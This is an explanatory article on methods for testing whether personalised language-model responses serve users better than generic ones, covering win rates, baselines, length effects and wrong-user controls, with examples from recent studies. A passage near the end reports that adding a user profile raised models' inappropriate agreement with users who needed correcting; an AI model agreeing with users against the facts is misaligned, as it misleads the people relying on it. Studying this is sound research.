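# Comparing personalised and generic language model responses: how to tell whether adaptation serves the user

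## What is compared when a response is adapted to its reader

A language model personalises a response when it adapts it to the person asking without being told to. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization in Practice*, describe personalisation as automatic customisation for an individual in place of a generic response, and they told their survey participants not to count anything a user asks for in the question itself. Simplifying an answer because the user typed "keep it simple" therefore doesn't count, but simplifying it because of stored information about the user does. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all carry information about a user from one conversation to the next, so many people may now receive personalised responses. To test whether these serve users better than a single response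 given to everyone, researchers usually put the two side by side and have somebody judge them.

Adapting a response to its reader can change its content, depth, order and tone. A generic answer to "How does lisinopril lower my blood pressure?" might explain that the drug blocks an enzyme the body uses to make angiotensin II, a hormone that narrows blood vessels, so the vessels relax and the pressure falls. It might add that some people get a dry cough or feel dizzy. For a nurse, the model can skip the explanation of the hormone and add that aldosterone falls, which can raise potassium and is why blood tests are needed. For a worried teenager whose doctor has just prescribed the drug, it might begin by saying that many people take it safely, describe what the first week may feel like, and only then compare the vessels to a hose that somebody has stopped squeezing.

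The pharmacology has to stay the same. Both readers need the correct mechanism and the warnings that swelling of the face or throat is an emergency and that the drug can harm an unborn child. The teenager's version may put these warnings more gently, but it cannot drop them to reassure the reader. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) deals with cases in which information about the user leads a model into factual errors.

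People seem to want personalisation more for subjective questions than for objective ones. Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 people in the United States whether they would want it for a range of questions, and participants wanted it for about 48% of the subjective questions and 34% of the objective ones. What to make for dinner ranked highest, at 66%, and a request for a Python function that computes a factorial ranked joint last, at 21%. A medical explanation has elements of both, since its facts are objective but the best way to explain them depends on the reader.

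The *user profile* is the information a model is given about a particular user, whether stated preferences, demographics or past conversations. The *adapted* (or personalised) response is the one the model produces with this profile. The *baseline* response answers the same question without it and is therefore the same for everyone.

### How a model adapts

The simplest method is to place the user profile in the prompt, the text the model reads before responding. Users can write the profile themselves, as they do with ChatGPT's Custom Instructions. Thurrott reports that OpenAI has kept this feature alongside its newer memory system. Researchers can also assemble a profile. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a short description of each person's demographics, averaging about 175 tokens (word fragments), and a fuller summary of the person's stated preferences and past ratings,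 averaging about 581. When the record is too long to include whole, a search step retrieves the few items relevant to the question. According to *When Personalization Misleads*, prompting of this general kind is the most widely deployed form of personalisation.

Memory systems fill in the profile automatically. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes how ChatGPT's memory changed. From April 2024, the system saved notes during a conversation, mostly on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that created memories from past chats without being asked, and the 2026 version bases the whole system on that process. It also updates memories as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. In OpenAI's example of why this is needed, a user who is back home in California wants takeaway food that evening, and a model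 with a stale memory lists all-night restaurants in Singapore, which is less useful than the baseline response would have been.

Training on a person's ratings works differently, because the information ends up in the numbers inside the model and not in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues started from ratings that people had given to pairs of responses. They gave each user a set of ten learned vectors, which the model receives ahead of the question, and trained these together with the model's own weights. For a prompt x, let y₁ be the response that user u preferred, y₂ the one that u rejected, π the model in training and π₀ the model at the start. Define

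m(u) = β log[π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

This quantity is large when training has raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. Training minimises the average of

−α log σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and u₀ is a generic user. The part weighted by α fits the individual, while the rest fits what users have in common and gives the model a default for new users. Kirk and colleagues also trained a second model on the pooled ratings without user vectors, which matters a good deal for what a comparison can show.

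According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, training needs a large amount of data from each user, risks fitting that user's quirks too closely, and takes much more computation than prompting or retrieval. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, got their best results from a hybrid method, in which a small classifier predicts one stylistic preference from a user's past messages and adds a matching instruction to the prompt.

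### One trial, from question to verdict

In a side-by-side comparison, a judge sees two or more responses to the same question and says which is better. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is a good example because the models had adapted to the judges themselves, 530 participants who had supplied ratings and profiles two years earlier and returned to test the results.

A participant typed an opening prompt, for example about a controversial issue in their country. Four models responded: an off-the-shelf Llama model as the baseline, the model trained on pooled ratings, the model trained with the participant's own vectors, and a model with the participant's profile in its prompt. The responses appeared in random positions under labels such as "Model A", so that neither a habit of choosing the left-hand text nor a belief about which system was better could systematically favour any model.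 The participant picked the response they preferred and then, separately, the one that felt most personalised. They then continued talking to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating each from 0 to 100 and naming a price they would pay for it. The early pick is especially useful because it compares responses to the same prompt, whereas the later judgements compare conversations that have diverged.

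Participants picked the individually trained model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, the baseline in 22.0% and the profile-in-prompt model in 17.7%. Chance would give 25% each. If we assume that the other options do not affect the choice between two models, we can compare the two using only the trials in which participants picked one of them. The individually trained model beats the baseline in 31.8 / (31.8 + 22.0), or about 59%, of those trials. The profile-in-prompt model beats the baseline in about 45%, in large part because its responses were shorter.

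The *win rate* is the proportion of comparisons that the adapted response wins. It needs a rule for ties, and the choice of rule can change the result. If the adapted response wins 46 of 100 comparisons, loses 34 and ties 20, its win rate is 46% when ties stay in the total and 57.5% when they are excluded.

| Rule for ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each tie counts as half a win | (46 + 10) / 100 | 56% |
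| Leave ties out | 46 / 80 | 57.5% |
| Ties count as failures to win | 46 / 100 | 46% |

Under the last rule, a clear lead comes out below one half, because 50% is no longer the break-even point. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) showed judges a generic and an adapted response in shuffled order and had them compare the two on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. They report that 54.6% of adapted responses were no better than the generic ones. That figure counts ties together with losses, so it does not mean that the generic response won most of the time. For the best models, the mean rating was slightly above neutral. Spohn and colleagues leave out ties and report the ratio of users for whom the adapted response scored higher to users for whom it scored lower. Their best result, 1.79, corresponds to a win rate of about 64% among users without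 a tie.

### Who gives the verdict

The user is the obvious judge, since the claim being tested is about them. But asking users is expensive. Kirk and colleagues had to find people whose data they already held and pay each of them for most of an hour.

Third-party annotators are easier to recruit than the users themselves. Zhang and colleagues took user attributes from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and had three paid annotators judge responses on behalf of people they had never met. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that disagreement probably reflects the annotators' own tastes, which is a problem because the judgments are meant to reflect the user's. Zhang and colleagues say that the user should ideally have the final word.

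Software provides the cheapest verdicts. An *automated judge* is a language model or trained scoring model that rates or compares responses in place of a person. A *simulated user* is a language model told to act as a person described in a written *persona*, and it may hold the conversation as well as judge it. Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. These verdicts are only as good as their agreement with real users, which can be measured and is often disappointing.

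### Why older benchmarks do not settle the matter

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that shaped much of the early work, checks a response against something the user has actually done instead of using judges. Each profile is a set of one person's past inputs and outputs, and the test is to produce that person's next output. Three of the seven tasks call for a label: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a viewer will give a film, or how many stars a reviewer will award. The other four call for text: a journalist's headline, a scholar's title, the subject line of an email, or a reworded tweet. The benchmark scores the text outputs with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with what the person actually wrote.

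The benchmark's targets come from real people, and its scoring is easy, repeatable and independent of any judge's taste. Adding items from the user's profile to the prompt raised a small fine-tuned model's accuracy on the citation task from 0.518, barely above chance, to 0.734. Researchers still rely on the benchmark. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) calls it the standard testbed for personalisation through the prompt, and *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses the same kinds of score.

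A person who consults an assistant reads the response instead of writing it, so ordinary conversation provides no user-written text to compare against. Spohn and colleagues make this objection to LaMP and its longer-text successor, LongLaMP. The teenager in the lisinopril example has never written an explanation of the drug, and a model that matched the teenager's own prose would be imitating a teenager instead of writing for one. Even on LaMP's own tasks, a headline that the journalist would have preferred to their own scores badly if it uses different words. The label tasks avoid the wording problem but test a narrower ability, since a system can predict that somebody will give a kettle two stars without being able to explain anything to them. The later *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) uses long answers to questions, which is much closer to what assistants do.

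### What a win can mean

Judges are therefore needed again, but their preferences can have several explanations, and no rule for ties can separate them. Suppose the teenager prefers the adapted response. It may have suited this teenager, who was frightened and needed the reassurance first. The comparison with a hose may simply be a good explanation that the nurse would have liked as well. Or the response may have opened with "Since you've been feeling anxious about this" and otherwise been no different from the baseline.

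Adapting a response can produce a *matching gain*, which appears only for the right person, or a *general gain*, which a response adapted to somebody else would share. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with an underwater camera. Without memory, the model gives a long compatibility checklist. With memory of the user's camera, housing and flashes, it names the part that fits, which would be useless to most other people. The improvement in LaMP's email task includes a general gain. The overlap score rose from 0.379 with no profile to 0.587 with the best use of the user's own emails, but one random item from the pool of all users' profiles raised it to 0.473, so close to half of the improvement did not depend on whose email it was.

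Ratings of personalisation are not a safe guide to adaptation, because both automated judges and people can give higher ratings to responses from models that had no information about the user. Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no such information, and an automated judge's personalisation score rose from 0.81 to 1.78. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants preferred the response that felt most personalised to them in 79% of trials, and the models ranked in the same order on both questions. Participants found the pooled model and the off-the-shelf baseline, which had no information about them, more personalised than the model that had their profile in its prompt.

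## Deciding which claim the comparison should test

Researchers who report that personalised responses are better may mean better than the response everyone gets now, better than responses adapted to someone else, or better than the best single response a model could give to everyone. Improving on the current response is usually the easiest of the three, but in the ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected, more than half of the adapted responses were no better than the current one.

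In the lisinopril example, a single explanation might serve both the teenager and the nurse almost as well as their own versions. It could open with reassurance, use the hose comparison and end with a note on potassium. If so, using the profile would add little for either reader.

### Scoring every response for every user

Let S(u, r) be the value of response r to user u, on a scale that means the same for every user. Call the baseline response b and the response adapted to user u rᵤ, and let v stand for any user other than u. For a single question:

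- Total gain = the average of S(u, rᵤ) − S(u, b) over all users
- General gain = the average of S(u, rᵥ) − S(u, b) over all pairs of different users
- Matching gain = the average of S(u, rᵤ) − S(u, rᵥ) over the same pairs
- Gain over the best single response = the average of S(u, rᵤ), minus the highest average that any one response would get if everyone received it

The total gain is the sum of the general gain and the matching gain, because S(u, rᵥ) cancels when we add them. Here is an invented example with three users and four responses.

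| User | Baseline | rA | rB | rC | Total gain | General gain | Matching gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 72 | 69 | 67 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 58 | 67 | 70 | 65 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 62 | 71 | 69 | 74 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 60 | 70 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The users' own responses average 72 and the baseline averages 60, so the total gain is 12 points. Every user prefers their own response to the baseline, so the win rate is 100%. But responses adapted to the other users average 68, which is 8 points above the baseline, so only 4 points of the gain depend on giving each person the right response. If everyone received rA, the best single response in the table, the average would be 70, so adaptation adds 2 points over that.

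Even those 2 points probably overstate the benefit of personalisation. The table has only four candidates, and adding more could raise the best average but never lower it. A single response written to suit all three users might well score above 70.

The gain over the best single response can't exceed a positive matching gain, and it is usually smaller. Suppose we picked one of the adapted responses at random and gave it to everyone. With n users, each user would get their own response 1/n of the time and somebody else's otherwise, so the expected score here is 72/3 + 2 × 68/3, or about 69.3. The best single response must do at least as well as a random pick, so the gain over it is at most (n − 1)/n times the matching gain, or about 2.7 here. If there is no matching gain, there is no gain over the best single response either, but there can be a matching gain without a gain over the best single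 response.

All of this assumes that a point means the same for user A as for user C. If C uses more of the scale, C's tastes will count for more in every average. A win rate avoids that problem but doesn't measure how much better the adapted responses are, since they would win every comparison even if they were ahead by only one point each time.

A gain that comes from changing the treatment for everyone can easily be mistaken for a benefit of personalisation. *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (2020) deals with a firm that gave every user a 30-day trial. It reports that 7 days worked best on average, and that two of the seven personalised methods ended up prescribing 7 days to everybody. Comparing those two methods with the firm's existing policy would appear to show that personalisation works, although both treated all users alike.

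### When matching helps but adapting does not

A response can suit its own user better than it suits anyone else and still be the wrong one to give them. Learning styles theories, which hold that people learn best when teaching fits their preferred way of taking in information, provide an example. *The Scientific Status of Learning Styles Theories* (Willingham, Hughes and Dobolyi, 2015) describes a hypothetical experiment in which "visual learners" remember more than "auditory learners" after a silent film and less after an audio recording, but both groups remember more after the film than after the recording.

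Suppose the visual learners score 80 after the film and 50 after the recording, while the auditory learners score 70 and 60. Matched teaching then averages 70 and mismatched teaching 60, a matching gain of 10. But showing everyone the film, the best single lesson, averages 75. Matching would therefore lower the average by 5 points compared with the film alone, even though the theory's prediction of a matching gain would be correct.

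An experiment with GPT-4 had a similar result, although it measured persuasion, not usefulness to the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, showed people messages adapted to their own attributes, messages adapted to incorrect attributes, or generic messages written without personal information. They measured how far each kind moved opinion compared with a control group. On support for NATO, the correctly adapted messages moved opinion by 5.62 percentage points and the incorrectly adapted ones by 0.96, so matching mattered a good deal, but the generic messages moved it by 8.37.

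The pattern varied by issue. On digital privacy, correct and incorrect adaptation had nearly the same effect (8.02 and 8.03 points). Averaged over four issues, the effects were 4.83 points for correct adaptation, 3.12 for incorrect adaptation and 6.20 for generic messages. Only the difference between incorrect adaptation and generic messages was statistically significant. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no clear advantage for customised messages over a single generic one. Both experiments used models that are now old. A newer model may adapt its messages better, but it may also write better generic ones.

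An adapted response can show a matching gain even when it is worse than the baseline, if the wrong profile does more damage than the right one. *Less Is Personal* guards against this in its method for learning which of a user's records to put in the prompt. The method compares each record with a similar one from another user, but credits the difference only if the user's whole profile gives better results than no profile.

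### What each design can test

| Design | Adapted responses beat the present baseline | They beat responses adapted to someone else | They beat the best single response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted against baseline | Tests this | Does not test this | Can only rule it out |
| Own against other users' | Does not test this | Tests this | Can only rule it out |
| Full grid of users and responses | Tests this | Tests this | Tests this, among the responses in the grid |

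The entries in the last column follow from the arithmetic. Everyone could receive the baseline response, so the best single response is at least as good as the baseline, and adapted responses that fail to beat the baseline cannot beat the best single response. Adapted responses also cannot beat the best single response without a matching gain, as long as the comparison covers the other users' responses fairly.

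Statisticians who study treatment decisions separate the same questions. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) compares a rule for choosing whom to treat with treating the same proportion of people at random, to test whether the rule picks the right people. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) notes that other measures compare such a rule with treating everyone. For language models, a wrong-user control serves the same purpose as the random rule. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) stress that swapping a user's history for another user's and removing it test different things.

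A full grid with 100 users needs 10,100 scores for a single question, counting the baseline. Researchers can estimate the total, general and matching gains with a small fraction of those scores if each user scores only the baseline, their own response and a few randomly chosen responses adapted to others. Finding the best single response takes more work because it requires a search.

One solution is to find the best generic version first, then compare personalised versions with it. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News) describes an experiment on political video ads that did this. The researchers tested many ads on more than 23,000 people to find the one that worked best overall. They then gave more than 5,000 other participants either that ad, a random ad, an ad chosen to suit the participant, or only basic information about the policy. Choosing an ad by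 one attribute, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Using several attributes added no further benefit, and the benefit differed considerably between the two policies advertised.

Beating the best single response is much stronger evidence for adaptation than beating an arbitrary baseline. That response needs to be chosen on separate data because the highest-scoring option in any test has probably been a little lucky. Choosing and measuring it on the same scores would overstate its quality, just as doing this with each user's favourite would overstate the benefit of adaptation.

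The claim to test depends on the decision being made. A developer deciding whether to switch on an existing feature can mostly rely on the total gain, since users will benefit whatever causes it. Anyone who says that a model has learned what a particular person needs should show a matching gain. A company should know the gain over the best single response before it starts collecting profiles, because a better generic response would spare users from handing over their information.

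### How much adaptation can add

Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, define the benefit of personalisation as the value of the best personalised policy minus the value of the best single intervention. In the notation used here, if a policy could choose freely for each user, the benefit would be

average over users of [maxᵣ S(u, r)] − maxᵣ [average over users of S(u, r)]

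This cannot be negative, because a policy that chooses freely for each user could always choose the same response for everyone. It is only a ceiling, because a real system has to guess which response each user would value most. Li and Brunskill note that finding the best option for every subgroup generally takes much more data than finding the best option overall, so a personalised policy can do worse than a generic one in practice. In the worked example, the actual gain equals the ceiling of 2 only because each user's personalised response happens to be the best one for them.

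The ceiling can be zero even when people differ. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022) explains that patients can vary in how much a treatment helps them while the ideal rule still gives all of them the same treatment. Li and Brunskill applied their test to a trial in which patients with chronic depression received a drug, psychotherapy or both, and found no significant benefit from personalising the choice. An earlier attempt to learn a personalised rule from the same trial produced one that recommended the combination for everyone.

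Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, illustrate the difference with two hypothetical tests of marketing messages. In the first, message A brings an average of 24.5 and message B 26.5, while sending each customer the better message brings 26.9. In the second, customers' responses vary just as much, but A averages 19.5 and B 31.5. No customer responds better to A, so personalising adds nothing to the 31.5 from sending everyone B.

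They identify three things that determine the gain from personalisation: how much people vary in their response to the same message, how far the messages differ in average quality, and how well a person's response to one message predicts their response to another. The last seems especially relevant to language models. If the adapted versions of an explanation differ only in their opening sentence, a user who likes one will probably like them all, so choosing between them would gain little.

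In two large field experiments on flu vaccine reminders, Shchetkina and Berman found that personalisation improved on the best single message by 4% in one and 18% in the other. The gain was larger in the second experiment mainly because people varied more in their response to the same message, which was due in large part to the more useful information available about them.

A theoretical model gives a sense of how fast the benefit can disappear. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) considers people choosing among many options, where ρ is the weight of individual taste and 1 − ρ the weight of quality that everyone agrees on. When both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, a common ranking has a value proportional to 1 − ρ, and perfect personalisation adds an amount proportional to

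√((1 − ρ)² + ρ²) − (1 − ρ)

Personalisation adds about 0.6% to the value of the common ranking if taste has a weight of 0.1, and about 41% if the weight is 0.5. Real questions need not follow this model, but it suggests that adaptation may add almost nothing to a good generic response where people mostly agree on what makes a good answer, as they might about a factorial function.

### The crossover standard

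Education researchers have argued for decades about whether teachers should adapt lessons to learning styles. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) sets out four strict requirements for evidence that they should. Researchers must divide learners into groups by style, randomly assign the members of each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The results must then show that the best method for one group is not the best for another.

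Pashler and colleagues call this pattern a crossover interaction. On a graph with the groups along the bottom and a line for each method, the lines must cross. No single method can be best for everyone, but one group may outscore the other under both methods, or the two groups may do equally well under one of them. The researchers accept that people have fairly stable preferences about how they study, but see no reason to infer that people learn more when teachers follow those preferences.

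For language models, the equivalent would be to group users in advance, show every user the responses adapted to each group, and have everyone use the same measure of value. Users can read several responses to one question, so random order can replace random assignment. The worked example passes this test because each user does best with a different response, but the film example fails it despite its matching gain of 10.

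Pashler and colleagues found only one study of learning styles that arguably met the standard, and they considered its evidence weak, partly because outlying scores had been removed without explanation. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) later combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants. Matched instruction beat unmatched instruction by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57), but only 26% of the outcome measures showed a crossover. Most of the studies were of low quality, and Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger concluded that the benefits were too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use. Matching can evidently produce an average gain even when a single method is best for most purposes.

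Adaptation can beat the best single response only if there is some form of crossover, because otherwise that single response would be at least as good for every user. But this standard is easy to apply too broadly, and adaptation can be worth having in several situations that seem to fail it.

In a footnote, Pashler and colleagues agree with a reviewer that sorting people may be worthwhile if a method helps one group and has no effect on the other. This can happen when the score leaves out a drawback, such as the time a response takes to read. Suppose a longer explanation raises beginners' scores by 10 points and doesn't change experts' scores. Judged by those scores alone, there is no crossover and no harm in giving everyone the longer version. But if the time spent reading it is as bad for each person as losing 3 points, beginners gain 7 and experts lose 3. With equal numbers of each, the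 average gain is 2 points if everyone gets the longer version and 3.5 if only beginners do. The crossover shows up only when the score includes reading time. Collecting and storing profiles also has drawbacks, which count against adaptation.

The best single response may also be impractical to find. A school can compare two ways of teaching fractions and use the better one for years, but a chatbot constantly receives new questions, and nobody can run a grid for each of them. A more realistic comparison is with a generic model that gives generally better responses, such as the one Kirk and colleagues trained on pooled ratings, which did nearly as well as their individually trained model. Until somebody builds such a model, users who receive adapted responses still get the general gain, but that gain isn't evidence that the model needed to know who they were.

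In another respect, the pattern alone is too lenient a test. The worked example has a complete crossover, yet adaptation adds only 2 points over rA. Pashler and colleagues say that an interaction should be large and robust, not just statistically significant, before anyone spends money on it. Reporting the gain over the best single response, after costs, therefore makes more sense than reporting only whether the lines cross.

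Adaptation can also be worth keeping if it benefits only some users. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared responses produced with and without a user profile on 1,000 cases from a Chinese AI assistant, using a scoring model trained on real users' choices. The adapted responses won only 45.2% of comparisons overall, but the results differed when users were grouped by how they had rated responses over 30 days. Adapted responses won 62.8% of comparisons among users the paper calls expressive and 61.3% among critical users, but 38.1% among those who gave light feedback.

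If real users agree with that judge, the best policy would be to adapt responses only for the expressive and critical groups, rather than for everyone or no one. Researchers would need to confirm this on new users before relying on it, because with five groups, one or two may appear to benefit by chance.

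## Choosing the baseline and the control responses

Any gain from adaptation depends on what researchers compare the adapted response with. Most often they use a response from the same model without the user profile. In *LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark that uses logs of people's behaviour as profiles, a model answers each question once with the logs and once without them, and an automated judge compares the two answers blind. Zhang and colleagues produced their generic responses the same way.

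This comparison isolates the effect of the profile only if the rest of the prompt stays the same. *Less Is Personal* keeps the instructions and the markers around the profile, but leaves the space between the markers empty. Keeping the instructions can still make the baseline worse, because a model told to draw on a user's history may apologise for not having one. *Less Is Personal* reduces this risk by instructing the model to use the history only when it is useful.

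The judge's criteria can favour the adapted response too. The judge in *LUNAR* scores how well a response covers the user's particular needs and whether it uses the logs to give more than generic advice. A response written without the logs will probably score poorly on both, however useful it is. So a high score shows that the model used the logs, but the user might have been just as happy with the baseline.

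### Models that have learned to expect a profile

Removing the profile is less fair when a model was trained to rely on one. Romanova and colleagues measured how much this matters on a news-categorisation task from an older version of LaMP. The model assigns an article to one of 15 categories, given a history of six earlier articles from the same user. The test set has 1,605 articles from 323 users. Always choosing the most common category would be right 47.6% of the time.

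Romanova and colleagues kept the weights of the language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fixed and trained smaller components around it, which compress the history into eight vectors and pass them to the model. They repeated the training from three random starting points and averaged the results.

With the user's own history, the system categorised 79.4% of articles correctly. A second system, which never saw a history in training or testing, reached 77.1%, so the gain over that baseline was 2.3 points. When the researchers instead masked the first system's history at test time, its accuracy fell to 74.5%, which made the gain appear to be 4.8 points. The difference between the two gains came from removing an input that the first system had been trained to use.

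The same problem could affect any model that learns from user data during training. The generic user in Kirk and colleagues' training method offers a partial solution. Switching to it would give a fairer baseline than deleting the user's vectors, which would leave the model with a kind of input it never received in training. An ordinary model that receives the profile only in its prompt has had no such training, but a developer who has spent weeks refining the prompt for adapted responses should still put similar effort into the baseline prompt.

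### A model tuned on everyone's ratings

Training on people's ratings can improve a model for everybody, so researchers who train on individual ratings also need a baseline trained on the same ratings without information about who gave them. Kirk and colleagues trained a pooled model of this kind. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated conversations with their individually trained model 5.8 points higher than those with the off-the-shelf model. The pooled model scored 4.3 points higher than the off-the-shelf model, so about three-quarters of the gain required no tailoring to the individual.

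The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant, but participants' rankings after their conversations did not clearly distinguish the individually trained models from the pooled models.

A pooled model can still adapt a little. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so a model can learn which style suits which kind of question. Somebody who asks how lisinopril affects "aldosterone-mediated potassium excretion" probably has some medical knowledge, and a pooled model may learn to answer accordingly. If the comparison is meant to decide whether to collect profiles, the baseline should include this adaptation, because it requires only the question.

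### Matching for length

The adapted response and the baseline may also differ in length, and that alone can decide the result. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the first responses averaged 262 characters for the model with a profile in its prompt, 306 for the off-the-shelf model and 355 for the two models trained on ratings. For each extra 100 characters, the odds that a participant would pick the response were 1.57 times as high.

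One remedy is to generate responses of similar length, as *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) does. Another is to adjust for length afterwards. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a statistical model in which the chance of winning depends on a difference in ability and an effect of length. Setting the length effect to zero gives an estimate of the win rate between responses of equal length.

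After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individually trained model kept a significant lead over the off-the-shelf model, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. The profile-in-prompt model's disadvantage in picks and rankings was no longer significant.

The baseline and the personalised response don't always need to be the same length, because a change in length may be part of the adaptation. The explanation of lisinopril written for the nurse is shorter because she already knows about the hormone involved, and padding it to match the baseline would remove some of the benefit. A length-matched baseline can test whether adaptation helps in ways other than length, but an unmatched one is closer to what users will receive.

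Adding a profile also makes the prompt longer, and long prompts can change how a model behaves. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) controlled for length in *From Preference Data to Personalization* when they measured how often 14 models agreed with users who needed correcting. Putting the user's profile directly before the question raised this inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A long analytical text about nobody in particular lowered it slightly, so the extra length did not cause the increase. But a conversation with a different person also raised it, so part of the effect did not depend on whose information the prompt contained. A comparison with an empty or irrelevant prompt could not have revealed this.

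### Giving the model somebody else's profile

Separating the matching gain from the general gain requires a wrong-user control, in which the model receives another person's profile but still writes the response for the original user. The simplest version shuffles the profiles at random so that nobody keeps their own. Scrambling the profile that an automated judge sees is a different control, which tests the judge.

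In the news experiment, accuracy was 79.3% with the user's own history, 77.1% for the system trained without histories, and 69.2% with a random user's history. The user's own history added only 2.2 points, so most of the 10.1-point gap between own and random histories comes from the harm done by the wrong history. That gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the system had learned something about each person.

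Replacing the user's history with a random person's also changes the topic. Suppose the system has to categorise an article about a tax on concert tickets, and the user's earlier articles are all about parliament, which makes "politics" a good guess. If we replace them with six film reviews by somebody else, the system becomes more likely to choose "entertainment", and accuracy will probably fall. It would fall even if the system had learned only the user's usual subject, and any other political writer's history might have worked as well.

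Two further results from Romanova and colleagues suggest that topic explains much of the 10.1 points. First, they replaced the articles in each history with only their category labels, such as six words naming the articles' sections. The user's own labels still beat a random user's by 8.7 points, or 86% of the full gap. Second, using the history instead of masking it raised accuracy by 9.7 points on test articles whose correct category appeared anywhere in the user's history, but lowered it by 0.7 points on the rest.

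In an earlier study, *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) instead kept the topic and changed the person. They gave a small model one past item along with each question on six LaMP tasks. Items from other users that were relevant to the question improved results on two tasks and worsened them on four. Random items from the user's own history did better on most tasks. Wu and colleagues concluded that whose history it is matters more than whether it resembles the question. But a random item from a political writer's history is still likely to be about politics, so their comparison doesn't fully separate the person from the topic either.

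In ordinary conversation, a random profile can do more obvious damage. The teenager might receive an explanation that begins "As a nurse, you'll know" and reject it for that reason alone. The adapted response would then seem to have a large matching gain, even if its explanation was no better suited to a teenager. Telling the model in every condition not to mention profile details would reduce this problem.

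### Closer matches

A stricter control uses the history of a similar user. Romanova and colleagues represented each history as a vector and paired users to make the histories as similar as possible overall, using each history once. The average similarity between a user's history and its replacement rose from 0.83 under the random shuffle to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

Other people's real histories can match a user's only to a limited degree, so the researchers also built synthetic ones. For each user, they chose six articles from other people's histories, adding one at a time to bring the set's average as close as possible to the user's own. These composites reached a similarity of 0.95. In the strictest version, each replacement article also had the same category as the one it replaced. Such a composite typically took its six articles from nearly as many people, so it matched the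 user's topics but didn't reflect any one person's consistent habits.

| History given to the system | Accuracy | Points above or below a system trained without histories | Lead of the user's own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | +2.3 | – |
| Composite matched on text and category | 78.4% | +1.3 | 0.9 |
| Composite matched on text | 78.2% | +1.1 | 1.2 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | −1.3 | 3.6 |
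| The user's own, masked at test time | 74.5% | −2.6 | 4.8 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | −7.9 | 10.1 |

For the rows with somebody else's history, the last two columns show the general gain and the matching gain, which add up to the total gain of 2.3 points, apart from rounding. The choice of control doesn't affect the total, but it greatly changes the split. With random histories, the general gain is strongly negative and the matching gain looks very large. With the closest composites, more than half of the total is a general gain that the user could have got from a mixture of strangers' articles on the right topics.

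Even the remaining 0.9 points are uncertain. One way of calculating the 95% interval gives 0.1 to 1.8, while another, which relies on only the three training runs, gives −0.3 to 2.1.

A similar user's profile can be a worse substitute than a dissimilar user's. *PRIME* (2025) replaced each user's profile with those of four other users, ranging from very similar to dissimilar, in a task of predicting which replies would persuade somebody. Every replacement worsened the results, and the most similar users' profiles worsened them most. *PRIME* attributes this to the system having learned fine-grained preferences, which made a similar person's profile more misleading than an obviously different one.

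That experiment replaced both the profile text and the model weights trained on each user, whereas Romanova and colleagues kept the trained system fixed and changed only the history. The tasks also differ, since two people who write about the same subjects probably need the same news categories, but two people who discuss the same subjects can find different arguments persuasive. Researchers who want a strict control should say what they have matched, because users who share topics may have little similarity in taste.

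### Users the system has not seen

All 323 users in the news experiment also appeared in the full training data, and nearly all were in the part used to train the main system. That system could therefore have learned their habits during training and used the history mainly to identify them. To test this, Romanova and colleagues split the users into two halves, trained on one half at a time and tested on both.

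For users from the training half, their own history scored 3.2 points higher than a similar user's (95% interval 0.9 to 5.7). For new users the advantage was 0.65 points (−1.1 to 2.2), which is compatible with no benefit or a modest one. The category-matched composite scored 0.4 points higher than new users' own histories, though that difference could easily be chance. Swapping in a random history still lowered new users' scores by 7.9 points, so anyone who ran only the random control would have concluded that the system adapted well to new users.

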